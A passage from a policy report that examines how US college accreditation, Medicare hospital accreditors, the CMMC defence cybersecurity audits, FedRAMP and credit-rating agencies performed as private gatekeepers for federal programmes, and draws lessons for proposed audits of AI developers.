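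Supporters see the old system as a cartel. *Trump Finalizes Accreditation Overhaul, Raising Concerns of Politicized Oversight* (Blake, 2026) quotes a statement in which Nicholas Kent, the Department's chief higher education official, used that word. In *Department of Education Releases New Accreditation Regulations* (Beltramini, 2026), the American Council of Trustees and Alumni, which campaigns for changes in how colleges are run, calls accreditation a "closed loop" of established bodies. Four new accreditors in a quarter of a century is good evidence that the list had become hard to join.

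The case for competition as a remedy is weaker. The Department concedes that little evidence exists on what happens when colleges switch accreditors, and relies on general economics instead. It cites a model by Alessandro Lizzeri in which a monopoly certifier reveals little about quality while competing certifiers reveal more. It also cites a study by Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, which found that restaurants improved once diners could see hygiene grades. But county inspectors awarded those grades, and restaurants could not choose a more lenient grader. The study supports publishing more detail about quality, which a single accreditor could do just as well.

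Student aid also differs from the market in Lizzeri's model, because a college that barely passes gets the same access to federal money as an excellent one. A strong college might pay for a demanding accreditor to impress applicants, but a weak college has a strong incentive to look for a lenient one. In 2019 the Department acknowledged that colleges with poorer results "could find more lenient accrediting agencies". It now says there will be no race to the bottom, because every accreditor must still meet the criteria for recognition. But those criteria cannot include a minimum pass mark, so accreditors have plenty of room to compete on leniency.

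The Department's argument about enforcement is better. If one accreditor serves a whole sector, officials hesitate to remove it from the list because doing so would endanger the aid of every student in that sector. With several accreditors available, they could remove a bad one and let its colleges move to another. This is plausible, provided that the others have enough staff to handle many new applicants at once and are willing to reject some of them.

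Critics object as much to the rule's politics as to its economics. Blake reports that dozens of higher education groups argued it would weaken peer review, lower the standards for new accreditors and intrude on colleges' independence. *Accreditation Needs Reform. ED’s Forthcoming Proposed Rule Misses the Mark* (Ha, 2026), from the education equity group EdTrust, predicts weaker accountability and more political influence. Trump had given critics grounds for suspicion in a 2023 campaign speech, when he pledged to reclaim universities from the "radical left" (NPR, *Trump proposed a 'secret weapon' to police colleges*, 2026). *The good, the bad, and the vague* (2026), from the free-speech group FIRE, finds that the rule strengthens protections for campus speech in some places but "invites trouble in others".

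Much of the legal dispute concerns the limits in section 496. The Department maintains that it is regulating whether accreditors are reliable and leaving the content of their standards to them. That is easy to accept for a rule on conflicts of interest but harder for a duty to consider intellectual diversity, since faculty and curricula are among the ten subjects on which Congress forbade regulation. However the courts rule, the Department that wants accreditors to press colleges on intellectual diversity also decides every five years whether those accreditors stay on the list. A later administration with opposite views could use the same power.

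The first big test will probably be the Commission for Public Higher Education, which several southern university systems founded in 2025. The Department had not yet recognised it when its representative joined the rulemaking committee in April 2026. According to *College Accreditation Rule Finalized* (Henderson, 2026), several state university systems, including those of Texas, Georgia and North Carolina, plan to move to the commission, and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, backs it. If the Department recognises it, state university systems will be able to get federal aid through an accreditor they helped create.

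## Did tying money to accreditation protect students and taxpayers?

Requiring accreditation for federal student aid has probably kept many sham schools out of the program, though nobody knows how many. It has a poor record of removing weak colleges already in the program, and researchers have found little sign that it improves the colleges that stay. An accreditor can do one of these jobs well and fail at the others, since a strict entry test, for instance, does nothing about a college that gets worse after passing it.

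### Keeping sham schools out

Fraudulent schools that never apply for accreditation, or fail to get it, barely appear in federal data. Several accreditors told Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), that turning away newcomers was a key way to uphold minimum standards, according to its report *Education Should Strengthen Oversight of Schools and Accreditors* (2014). Getting accredited is also expensive. *College Accreditation Does Not Guarantee Good Student Outcomes*, from the think tank FREOPP, cites an estimate of more than $300,000 in direct and indirect costs for the average college. The expense must deter owners who hope to open a school, collect aid for a year or two and disappear, but it also deters honest newcomers.

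Some fraudulent colleges gained accreditation and kept it for years. FastTrain, a for-profit college, fabricated high school diplomas and enrolled ineligible students from as early as 2009, according to a Justice Department complaint that the Center for American Progress (2016) describes. It closed in 2012, about six weeks after an FBI raid. A jury later convicted its former president of stealing more than $6.6 million in federal aid.

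The problem was wider in the 1980s, after new accreditors formed to serve for-profit trade schools. Flores describes years of high loan defaults at for-profit colleges. Student Defense's *Putting Taxpayers and Students First* recounts that a 1991 Senate report called for "major, and in some areas, drastic reform" of student aid. A school needs approval from only one listed accreditor, so in practice the most lenient one sets the entry standard.

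### Which colleges did accreditors punish?

GAO matched the sanctions that accreditors reported between October 2009 and March 2014 with federal data on the schools. Accreditors issued at least 984 sanctions to 621 schools, about 8 per cent of their members. They put 328 schools on probation and ended the accreditation of 66, fewer than 1 per cent. Sanction rates ranged from zero at some accreditors to 41 per cent at another.

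Terminating few schools would be no cause for alarm if those schools were the worst ones. To test whether they were, GAO combined several student outcomes, such as graduation and loan default rates, into one indicator and compared the weakest quarter of schools with the strongest. Overall, accreditors were no more likely to terminate the weak schools or put them on probation than the strong ones. But regional accreditors, whose members were mostly public and non-profit colleges, differed from national ones, whose members were mostly for-profit. The table shows whether each group acted significantly more often against weaker schools.

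| Weakness | Regional accreditors | National accreditors |
|---|---|---|
| Student outcomes combined | Yes | No |
| High default rate | Yes | No |
| Low graduation rate | Yes | No |
| High dropout rate | Yes | No |
| Low retention rate | Yes | No |
| Many borrowers with loan payments on hold | No | No |
| Weak finances | Yes | Yes |

National accreditors often set numerical targets for student results, while regional ones typically let colleges define success for themselves. Yet the regional accreditors' sanctions were more closely tied to student results, so setting a numerical target evidently did not guarantee that an accreditor would enforce it. Both groups acted against colleges with weak finances. Finances are easier to judge than student results because there are audited accounts and accepted financial ratios.

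GAO's result did not change when it allowed for differences in students' income, race, age and part-time study. However, its data were incomplete because the federal graduation rate covered only first-time, full-time students, and the government did not collect the job placement rates that some accreditors use. Accreditors may also have pressed weak schools to improve without formally sanctioning them. In a separate study that the Christensen Institute summarises, Leschly and Guzman similarly found that low graduation rates, high default rates and low earnings did not make discipline more likely.

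Accreditors look somewhat better in a later study of degree-granting colleges, *Bobbing for Bad Apples* (Klasik and Hutt, 2018), which examined accreditation actions from 2011 to 2015. Four-year colleges that lost accreditation had an average graduation rate of 37 per cent, and those on probation 31 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for colleges in good standing. Yet about 151 four-year colleges in good standing had lower graduation rates than any college that had lost accreditation.

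At two-year colleges the pattern reversed, and those in trouble generally graduated more of their students. This may be a quirk of the data, in which a student who transfers to a four-year college counts as a dropout. Klasik and Hutt conclude that accreditors and statistics measure different kinds of quality. That is a reasonable defence of a community college whose students transfer, but it is less convincing for the 151 four-year colleges unless their accreditors could explain why so few students finished.

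### The ACICS case

The Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) mainly accredited for-profit colleges. In 2016 those colleges enrolled more than 361,000 students and received almost $5 billion in federal aid. According to *On to the Next*, a study by Robinson and Klebs for the think tank Third Way, ACICS continued, despite findings of widespread fraud, to accredit campuses of two large chains that later collapsed, Corinthian Colleges and ITT Technical Institute.

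ACICS applied to renew its recognition in January 2016, and a decision letter from the U.S. Department of Education (2021) describes what followed. In March, staff asked ACICS about Corinthian, ITT and other members that had faced major investigations and lawsuits. In June they reported that ACICS failed 21 of the recognition criteria, and that in many cases it had known of misconduct at its colleges and not dealt with it properly. NACIQI, the advisory committee, voted 10 to 3 for ending its recognition. A senior official agreed in September, and Secretary John King upheld the decision on 12 December. ACICS argued throughout that it was making changes and could comply fully within a year.

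ACICS sued three days later and won on procedural grounds in March 2018. It had sent the Department a second batch of evidence in May 2016, which staff set aside because the committee was about to meet. The judge ruled that the Department should have considered that evidence, and sent the case back without finding that ACICS was a good accreditor. Secretary Betsy DeVos then restored its recognition, backdated to December 2016, while the Department reconsidered the case.

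Meanwhile, career staff had reviewed a separate application from ACICS and found that it failed 57 of 93 criteria. The Center for American Progress reported that the Department left these findings out of DeVos's review. ACICS said the staff's draft contained numerous errors. In November 2018 DeVos found that ACICS met all but two criteria and gave it 12 months to fix those. *Student Outcomes at Colleges Approved by the Accreditor ACICS* (Veterans Education Success, 2018) calculated that, around that time, 70 per cent of students at its remaining colleges earned no more than a high school graduate.

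In February 2020 USA Today reported that it could find no students or faculty at Reagan National University, which ACICS had accredited. The Department opened an inquiry, one of four concurrent reviews of ACICS. In January 2021 staff reported twelve failures under seven criteria, including too little staff and money and inadequate checks during college visits. The committee again recommended removal, and a senior official removed ACICS in June 2021. ACICS lost its appeal on 19 August 2022, more than six years after staff first recommended its removal. ACICS (2022) still maintained that it had substantially complied with any reasonable reading of the criteria, but it did not go to court again and announced that it would dissolve.

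By then the decision affected only 27 colleges with about 3,800 students, according to Ferguson (2022). Most of the others had left or closed after the first removal, which gave them 18 months to find another accreditor. So removal from the list had a large effect, mostly while the 2016 decision was in force.

### What happened to the colleges and students

When the 18 months ended in June 2018, 111 colleges had found another accreditor, 61 had closed and 85 still had no new accreditor, according to the Center for American Progress. Those 85 had enrolled just under 111,000 students in 2016–17 and received $772 million in federal aid. Most of them would probably have closed if DeVos's order two months earlier had not lifted the deadline.

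Many of those students attended colleges owned by one company, Education Corporation of America. Another accreditor had just rejected the company's Virginia College, saying that 31 of its 33 campuses missed minimum standards for graduation and job placement. The company replied that the reviewers had seen fewer than half of the campuses. Because ACICS was back on the list, it could keep Virginia College eligible for aid. Student Defense's *School Closures and Student Harms* reports that ACICS eventually withdrew the company's accreditation and that the company closed one day later. The delay let students keep borrowing for courses they could not finish there.

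Robinson and Klebs later traced 269 colleges that ACICS had accredited in 2018 or shortly before. By 2022, 118 of them had closed or lost access to federal aid. Another 52 had moved to the Accrediting Commission of Career Schools and Colleges (ACCSC), which also mainly accredits for-profit colleges. Of the 41 colleges in this second group with usable data, nearly 60 per cent gave students no financial return, on a measure that compares what students pay with how much more they earn than a typical high school graduate. The measure does not show how the same students would have fared elsewhere. Still, many colleges with poor results evidently kept their federal money by changing accreditors.

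Taxpayers paid again when the government forgave loans that students had taken out to attend the failed chains. In June 2022, the Biden administration discharged debts of former Corinthian students, according to BestColleges' *Education Dept. Drops Embattled College Accreditor ACICS*. If the accreditation requirement had excluded Corinthian earlier, it would have saved that money and the students' time.

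### Did colleges inside the gate improve?

Nearly every large college is accredited, so researchers have few similar unaccredited ones to compare. They can more easily test whether a change in accreditors' methods affects student outcomes. Ithaka S+R's *Understanding the Impact of Data-Driven Accreditor Practices on Student Outcomes*, published in February 2026, tested this for the seven formerly regional accreditors. Between 2014 and 2023, most of them began using student data in new ways, such as publishing dashboards of outcomes or comparing each college with its peers. The accreditors started in different years, so the researchers could compare changes in outcomes at colleges whose accreditor had adopted such a practice with changes at colleges whose accreditor had not yet adopted one.

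The gains were modest and short-lived. Four-year colleges kept slightly more of their students and had slightly lower default rates, and graduation rates at two-year colleges improved somewhat. Using several practices or keeping them for longer did not strengthen the effect. The study covered only seven accreditors, so other changes an accreditor made in the same year could easily distort the estimate. It also left out colleges that lost or gained accreditation during the period, so it cannot show what a credible threat of removal might achieve. It does suggest that publishing better data will do little unless poor results have consequences.

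For-profit schools allow a more direct comparison, because many operate without federal aid. Official counts miss these schools, so Cellini and Goldin (2014), in *Does Federal Student Aid Raise Tuition?*, found them in state administrative records. Including them doubled the count of for-profit schools and raised the count of students by a third. They then compared tuition at schools with and without access to aid. According to Reason magazine, they controlled for enrolment, programme length, programme type and county, among other factors.

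Cellini and Goldin (2012), in the working paper version of *Does Federal Student Aid Raise Tuition?*, found that schools with access to federal aid charged about 78 per cent more than comparable schools without it. The difference roughly equalled the grants and loan subsidies that students received, so much of the public money apparently went to the schools' owners instead of making courses cheaper. Schools under the first GI Bill had also set their prices by what the government would pay.

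Schools with access to aid may be better in ways the estimate's controls miss, and they have to recover the cost of accreditation. Because accreditation and aid come together, the comparison cannot separate their effects. It also does not apply to all colleges. In a letter published by House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats, Cellini wrote that there is no compelling evidence that federal aid raises tuition at public and non-profit colleges. Still, the result shows that meeting the accreditation requirement did not keep prices down. Accreditors once had to check tuition and fees, but Congress dropped that duty in 1998.

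### Why accreditors enforced so little

Accreditors depend on the colleges they judge for dues and most of their volunteer reviewers, so an accreditor that expels a large chain loses income and may anger its other members. Veterans Education Success' *Title IV Accreditation Regulatory Capture and Competition* (2026) argues that colleges have "substantially captured" the system, and that adding more accreditors is unlikely to help. Accreditors also have little money for difficult investigations. Miller told a House committee in written testimony that the 12 main accreditors spent $75 million on quality assurance in 2013. For each dollar they spent, their accreditation gave colleges access to nearly $1,700 of federal aid.

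Withdrawing accreditation cuts off a college's federal aid, which is often too severe a penalty to use. Many colleges cannot survive without that aid, and a sudden closure hurts the students whom the accreditor is meant to protect. One accreditor's representative told GAO that policymakers complain about too few terminations, while people near a terminated college complain that the accreditor is too harsh. According to Klasik and Hutt, accreditors also hesitate to impose minor sanctions because they fear lawsuits. They suggest graded penalties, such as a 10 per cent cut in a college's aid after repeated poor results. Making federal money for AI developers depend on a pass-or-fail audit would create the same reluctance, especially if a federal agency already relied on the developer's system.

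A college can also look for another accreditor. Few did so after 2020, so the threat of leaving probably doesn't explain leniency everywhere. The threat matters more when a college is about to fail and needs a more lenient accreditor.

Accreditors approved colleges leaving ACICS at very different rates. By June 2018 the Accrediting Bureau of Health Education Schools had approved 31 of its 34 applicants, while the Accrediting Council for Continuing Education and Training had approved 3 of 44. The applicants were not the same, so the gap doesn't prove that one accreditor was lenient. But the second accreditor's record shows that competition need not make every accreditor lax, even when dozens of potential paying clients apply.

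Finally, accreditors and the Department both spend much of their effort checking procedures. Congress encouraged this by limiting federal standards for student achievement, and its 1998 law ended accreditors' duties to investigate default rates and make unannounced visits. Accreditors seeking renewal largely choose their own evidence, and Department officials admitted to GAO that an accreditor could easily hide problematic documents. In 2018 the senior official who reviewed ACICS accepted its written policies and its examples of applying them. Less than two years later, reporters looked for students at Reagan National University, which ACICS had accredited, and found none.

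### What counts in accreditation's favour

Peer review let the government fund colleges for decades without federal officials judging what they taught. This benefit is real but hard to measure. Even the Center for American Progress, which has long criticised lax accreditors, objects that the 2026 rules could give Washington more influence over academic judgments.

The fair comparison for accreditation is federal aid with weaker screening or none, not perfect screening. The closest example is the first GI Bill, which had widespread fraud. The schools that Cellini and Goldin found outside the aid system are a poor substitute for that comparison. Many had survived for years, but their students were not spending federal student aid, so an owner who wanted to defraud the programme had little to gain from running one.

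The Department deserves much of the blame. It can restrict a college's aid without waiting for an accreditor to act, and the Center for American Progress (2019) argues that weak federal oversight of accreditors let low-quality colleges keep drawing billions. GAO found no sign that the Department had followed up on 36 of the 93 aid-funded schools that accreditors put on probation in fiscal year 2012. In three of ten cases GAO examined closely, the analyst responsible for the school had no record of the accreditor's sanction. One official said the team would never respond to probations because there were too many to track, although they affected fewer than 100 of more than 6,000 schools. A federal agency that relied on AI auditors could also fail to act on their warnings if nobody had the job of reading and following up on them.

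## What happened when other federal programmes relied on approved private assessors?

The federal government also relies on private assessors outside education. Hospitals can qualify for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, by passing a private accreditor's inspection. The Department of Defense planned to make many suppliers pass a private cybersecurity audit, and cloud companies that sell to federal agencies hire assessors from a recognised list. Financial regulators long used credit ratings to decide how much capital a firm had to hold. The hospital, defence and credit-rating arrangements ran into serious trouble, and there is too little public evidence to judge the one for cloud services.

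| | Medicare | Defence contracts (CMMC) | Cloud services (FedRAMP) | Credit ratings before 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves the assessor | The agency that runs Medicare | A private body working with the Department of Defense | A federal programme office | Securities and Exchange Commission |
| What depends on the verdict | Eligibility for Medicare payments | Eligibility for some contracts | A certification that agencies use when choosing services | Capital requirements and what some funds could buy |
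| Pays the assessor | Hospital | Contractor | Cloud company | Mostly the issuer of the bond |
| Government's check | Repeat inspections until 2020, observation from 2027 | Assessment of each audit firm's own security | Officials review the assessor's evidence | Very little until 2007 |
| Record | Accreditors missed serious faults at 42% of hospitals rechecked in 2019 | Compulsory audits suspended before they began | Accuracy largely unknown | Mass downgrades of top-rated mortgage securities |

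### Medicare

A hospital must meet federal health and safety rules before Medicare will pay it. State inspectors can check the hospital, or the hospital can pay an accreditor approved by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. If the accreditor passes the hospital, CMS "deems" it to have met the federal rules. Accreditation is therefore optional, as it was under the 1952 GI Bill.

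Most hospitals choose the private route. In fiscal year 2021, 82 per cent of those in Medicare had deemed status, according to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025). A shortage of state inspectors encourages new facilities to use private accreditors too. CMS tells states to give low priority to first inspections that an accreditor could do, so a new facility can usually start earning Medicare money sooner by hiring an accreditor.

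Nine accreditors have CMS approval. CMS compares each accreditor's standards with the federal ones, examines the accreditor's inspection methods, staff and finances, and grants approval for up to six years. It must decide within 210 days of receiving a complete application. Unlike the Department of Education, CMS can reject an accreditor whose standards fall below the federal ones. For decades, the largest accreditor, the Joint Commission, did not need this approval for its hospital programme because the programme had a special status in law. That status ended in July 2010, and the Joint Commission still accredits about five in six deemed hospitals.

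#### What the repeat inspections found

To test the accreditors, CMS had state inspectors fully reinspect a sample of facilities within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, without knowing what the accreditor had found. CMS then looked at the most serious class of faults, those that substantially limit a facility's ability to give adequate care or endanger patients. If the state team cited such a fault and the accreditor had cited nothing comparable, CMS counted the accreditor's inspection as a miss. It called the share of misses the "disparity rate".

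| Type of facility | Rechecked, fiscal 2019 | State found serious faults | Accreditor missed at least one | Disparity rate, fiscal 2019 | Disparity rate, October 2019 to March 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 45% of 40 |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 20 | 12 | 9 | 45% | 100% of 5 |
| Small rural hospitals | 13 | 7 | 6 | 46% | 42% of 12 |
| Outpatient surgery centres | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% | 18% of 28 |
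| Hospices | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% | 20% of 15 |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 12% of 33 |

The disparity rate makes accreditors look better than they were, because it includes facilities with no serious faults to miss. In 2019, state inspectors found serious faults at 48 of the 99 hospitals, and accreditors had missed at least one at 42 of those 48, or 88 per cent. In the following months, they missed at least one at 18 of 19 such hospitals. Home health agencies had a low disparity rate mainly because so few of them had serious faults. Where state inspectors found some, accreditors did no better than at hospitals.

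CMS warns that a high rate does not necessarily mean an accreditor did poor work. Conditions can change within 60 days, and the samples were small. Many of the faults concerned buildings and fire safety, not medical care. CMS also did not report how often two state teams would agree about the same hospital, so some of the misses may be ordinary disagreements between inspectors. Still, disagreement and bad timing are unlikely to explain 42 cases out of 48.

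CMS also scored accreditors on their paperwork, such as whether they notified hospitals of results on time and kept a federal database up to date. Their average scores between 2017 and 2019 ranged from 85 to 99 per cent. CMS later acknowledged that these scores measured administrative work and not the quality of inspections, and it stopped using the measures in 2020.

Accreditors rarely reject a hospital. In fiscal 2021 the Joint Commission inspected hospitals 913 times and denied accreditation 4 times, while DNV, a smaller competitor, carried out 167 inspections and denied accreditation 13 times. More of DNV's inspections were of new applicants, which an accreditor must turn down if it finds a serious fault, so the gap does not prove that the Joint Commission was lenient. But CMS found that accreditors sometimes recorded faults as less serious than their own inspectors' notes implied, which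 keeps denials down.

The hospital system handles failure fairly well once somebody notices it. When state inspectors find a serious fault, CMS removes the hospital's deemed status and puts it under state supervision until it fixes the problem. The hospital loses Medicare funding only if it doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time. A college that loses its accreditor has no comparable public body to supervise it while it recovers.

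#### Why CMS stopped rechecking

CMS suspended the repeat inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In June 2026 it abolished them in a final rule, CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026), which takes effect in June 2027. The figures from early 2020 may therefore be the last from repeat inspections.

Government observers will instead accompany accreditors on their inspections. CMS first tried this at 30 facilities in 17 states in 2018 and 2019, and found weaknesses that a disparity rate could not have shown. Some accreditors kept to a strict timetable even when a problem needed more investigation. Some used yes-or-no checklists that could miss subtle, widespread faults, and some apparently accepted a hospital's claim that it complied without looking at documents or watching staff. Observers can also point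 out mistakes during the inspection.

Most commenters wanted CMS to phase out the repeat inspections. They objected that hospitals underwent two full inspections in two months, that CMS had too few inspectors, and that visits on different dates could not be fairly compared. These complaints are reasonable, but the replacement has a serious weakness because it mostly measures whether the accreditor examined everything it should have. An accreditor that examines 75 of 100 required items gets a "process disparity rate" of 25 per cent. One that examines all 100 but wrongly passes the hospital on ten of them could get a rate of zero, although an alert observer might object.

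Inspectors may also work harder when watched. CMS had worried that accreditors would send their best teams to observed inspections. It reports that they did not in the trials, but this doesn't show whether an ordinary team behaves normally with a federal observer present. Under the new rule, observers should arrive without warning the accreditor, but CMS admits that it may have to relax this requirement because the two teams' travel is so hard to coordinate.

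The same rule restricts accreditors' consulting. Some sold hospitals "mock surveys", rehearsals for the inspection that the same accreditor would later carry out. From 2027, according to CMS (2026), an accreditor may not sell one before a facility's first inspection or in the 12 months before a renewal. Since accreditation can last three years, this seems to allow mock surveys earlier in the cycle. Accreditors that perform badly will also have to publish a plan to improve.

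A memo by CMS (2026) describes more basic problems with accreditors that the agency had approved and supervised for years. Some warned facilities of inspections or let them choose periods when none would take place. Some facilities kept their accreditation after Medicare had expelled them.

### Defence contracting

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the closest of the four to an AI funding gate, because it was meant to make contracts depend on an audit by an authorised firm. The Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, created it in 2019 to check how contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information. A private organisation, the Cyber AB, authorises the assessment firms, and contractors hire and pay them.

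The programme has three levels, according to ExecutiveGov. Level 1 covers basic safeguards. Level 2 requires all 110 security controls in a publication by NIST, the federal standards institute. Level 3 adds protection against more advanced attackers. Most of the argument has been about Level 2.

The Department planned to introduce the requirements over three years. The dates below come from the Department of War's *Phased Implementation of CMMC Requirements Has Begun!* (2025) and, for the later phases, GovDataHosting's *The Self-Assessment Grace Period Is Ending*.

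- **Phase 1, 10 November 2025:** contractors mostly assess themselves at Levels 1 and 2.
- **Phase 2, 10 November 2026:** most new contracts involving the protected information require a Level 2 certificate from an outside assessor.
- **Phase 3, November 2027:** Level 3 requirements begin.
- **Phase 4, November 2028:** the programme applies in full.

#### Too few assessors, and too few contractors ready

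In early 2026, about 97 firms were authorised to assess contractors, while more than 80,000 organisations needed a CMMC Level 2 certificate, or more than 800 per firm, according to Continuum GRC's *The November 2026 CMMC Deadline and What to Expect*. In Host's *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (2026), experts said the Pentagon needed thousands of assessors to reduce fees and waiting times.

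Certification was slow partly because there were too few assessors and partly because many contractors were not ready for an audit. ISI Defense's *CMMC Bottleneck* reports that assessors completed 125 certifications in February, of a possible 1,496, and had used less than a tenth of their capacity on average since the programme started. They spent their time on advice and mock assessments instead. ISI Defense and Continuum GRC both sell compliance services and benefit when contractors worry about the deadline, but their figures are consistent with each other. At full capacity, the assessors could have certified about 13,500 contractors between February and November, a sixth of the 80,000 total. At February's actual pace, certifying all 80,000 would have taken more than fifty years.

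The lack of readiness is revealing because CMMC checked whether contractors met security requirements that already applied to them. Some firms may have delayed only because no contract yet required a certificate. But if most contractors had been following the rules, far more should have been able to pass an audit at short notice. The prospect of an outside check probably exposed a good deal of non-compliance that self-assessment had hidden.

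#### The suspension

The Pentagon suspended Phase 2 on 13 July 2026, four months before it was due. Wakeman (2026) reported in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* that self-assessments would continue. According to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026), officials feared that the requirement would drive many businesses out of defence work, and cited an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses more than $7 billion. That figure presumably includes the auditors' fees and the cost of installing the security controls, which small firms should already have been paying for.

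SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that more than 1,100 contractors and others answered the Department's request for comments, and over half supported the pause. This is weak evidence about whether the audits were worthwhile, since firms facing a costly test had an obvious reason to write in. The Department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, made the more substantial criticism that CMMC relied too much on assessments at a single point in time. A certificate describes a company's security on the day of the audit, and the company may change its systems the next week.

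Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that by late October the reform task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to fix the programme. Contractors must still protect the information, and the Department is checking them through self-assessments and some government-led evaluations.

The compulsory stage never began, so this case cannot show whether compulsory outside audits would have made contractors more secure. The suspension may make a second attempt harder. Contractors that paid for an early audit now compete against those that waited and saved the money, and assessment firms that hired staff for November lost much of the demand they had expected. Both will probably be slower to believe the next deadline.

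### Cloud services

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews the security of cloud services for the whole government, so that each agency does not have to start from scratch. A 2011 memorandum required it to set up a scheme for consistent, independent assessments. The approved firms were long known as third-party assessment organisations, but FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* now calls them "independent assessment services".

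The cloud company chooses and pays an assessor, which tests whether the company's security controls work as described. FedRAMP reviews the evidence and decides whether to certify the service. Certification does not oblige any agency to use the service, and each agency decides for itself whether the service is safe enough for its data. The agency's decision is known as an authorisation to operate. FedRAMP recently stopped using the word "authorisation" for its own step because people kept confusing it with the agency's decision.

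Two sets of officials therefore have to accept an assessor's favourable opinion. This takes longer than CMS's approach, in which the government normally accepts the accreditor's decision in place of its own, but it gives officials two chances to catch a mistake. It is unclear how often they catch one. FedRAMP has no well-known equivalent of Medicare's repeat inspections, and without one, the absence of a scandal is weak evidence of the assessors' quality.

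Even the price of an assessment is uncertain. Congress asked for information on it in the FedRAMP Authorization Act of 2022, but FedRAMP (2026) did not propose making cloud companies report what they pay until January 2026. The law firm Wiley notes in *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process* that companies and assessors may regard these costs as sensitive, and that FedRAMP promised not to share them unless the law requires it.

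#### The 2026 redesign

In June 2026 FedRAMP introduced consolidated rules and opened a faster route to certification, called 20x, to all cloud companies ready for it (FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026)). By early November, the first company had obtained full certification at Class C, one of four classes.

The assessor's job has become narrower. Assessors used to write an assessment plan and a separate report, and recommend whether the service should pass. FedRAMP explains that under the new rules they no longer make an overall recommendation. They give their findings to the cloud company, which keeps them in its own security record and is responsible for the whole application. Assessors may offer general advice during the work, but may not tell a client that a particular fix will earn a pass.

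Removing the recommendation is sensible. Assessors feel the most pressure when they must say yes or no to a paying client, and officials who receive a clear "yes" are tempted to read no further. Now officials have to look at the findings and reach their own conclusion. The drawback is that FedRAMP needs enough skilled staff to do this.

Letting the company hold the findings is riskier, since it could present them selectively. FedRAMP partly guards against this by expecting the assessor to take part in its review alongside the company, so officials can question the assessor directly. The system is too new to have a track record.

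### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, began using ratings in its rules on how much capital brokers must hold. A broker could hold less capital against a bond with a high rating if the rating came from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization". The phrase resembles the "nationally recognized accrediting agencies" of the 1952 GI Bill, and the SEC, like Congress, did not define its term.

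Other regulators adopted the SEC's list of recognised rating agencies. Ratings came to affect what money market funds could buy and how much capital banks and insurers needed, so bond issuers needed a recognised rating to reach many investors. An agency on the list could therefore sell ratings even if investors doubted its opinions.

#### How the list protected incumbents

The SEC started with three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. Others had to ask its staff for a letter, and the most important test was whether the main users of ratings already accepted the agency as credible. This test was hard for newcomers to pass because investors had little use for ratings that did not count under the rules. A new college accreditor has similar trouble finding its first clients. The SEC added only a handful of agencies over the next 25 years, and by the end of 2000 mergers had reduced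 the list to the original three.

The SEC did little to supervise the agencies once they were on the list. All three rated the energy company Enron as a safe investment until four days before it went bankrupt in December 2001. Congress held hearings but did not pass a law on recognition until 2006.

#### What happened before 2008

Since the 1970s the rating agencies had earned most of their fees from the issuers whose bonds they rated. This worked tolerably for ordinary corporate bonds, perhaps because there were thousands of issuers and no single one contributed much to an agency's income. But a small number of investment banks put together a large share of mortgage securities. These banks brought the agencies a lot of lucrative work and could take the next deal to a competitor if they disliked a rating.

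The products were also new. Banks combined thousands of home loans and divided the income into layers, with the lowest layers absorbing the first losses. The agencies gave the top layers their highest rating, AAA, based on models that underestimated how many borrowers would default together if house prices fell nationwide. The agencies had little experience of such a fall to test the models against.

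The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, reported in 2011 that Moody's had downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006. The Commission called the three agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown". Because so many rules referred to ratings, the downgrades also forced some holders to raise capital or sell, which pushed prices down further.

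It is still debatable how much to blame the payments and how much to blame the models. Honest analysts could have made the same mistake about house prices, but an agency that relied on a few banks for its most profitable business had a strong reason not to look hard for flaws in a model that produced AAA ratings.

#### Why Congress removed ratings from the rules

The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 replaced the staff letters with formal registration and made it easier to join the list. It also barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, a limit much like the one on the Department of Education. The new system began in mid-2007, after the agencies had rated most of the securities that would fail.

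In 2010 Congress went further with the Dodd-Frank Act, which required every federal agency to replace any reliance on credit ratings in its rules with another standard of creditworthiness. Supporters argued that official reliance had made ratings seem more dependable than they were and had discouraged investors from making their own checks. The Act also created an office at the SEC to examine each registered rating agency every year.

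Regulators needed years to comply because they had to find replacements for the ratings. American bank regulators, for example, switched to country risk scores from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, for lending to foreign governments. Investors kept using ratings after the list lost its legal force, and the three original agencies, whose dominance the list had helped to create, still issue more than 90 per cent of them.

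### Which features went with better results?

Four cases cannot establish cause, especially when the programmes differ in size, subject and age, and their failures range from missed fire hazards to a worldwide financial crisis. They can still help rule out simple explanations, such as that results depend only on who pays the assessor. In all four, the assessed organisation normally paid, so payment may help explain why problems were so common, but it cannot explain why one programme did better than another.

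Clear federal standards were not enough either. CMS could tell accreditors exactly what a hospital had to achieve, and they still missed most of the serious problems that state inspectors found. Medicare differed from the other programmes because inspectors rechecked some of the hospitals that accreditors had approved. Its accreditors have the worst documented record of any assessors here outside finance, mainly because CMS recorded what they missed. Rechecking 3 per cent of deemed hospitals in a year revealed a problem that the paperwork scores had not shown at all. AI audits have even less of a track record, so some form of recheck would be worth considerable effort to arrange.

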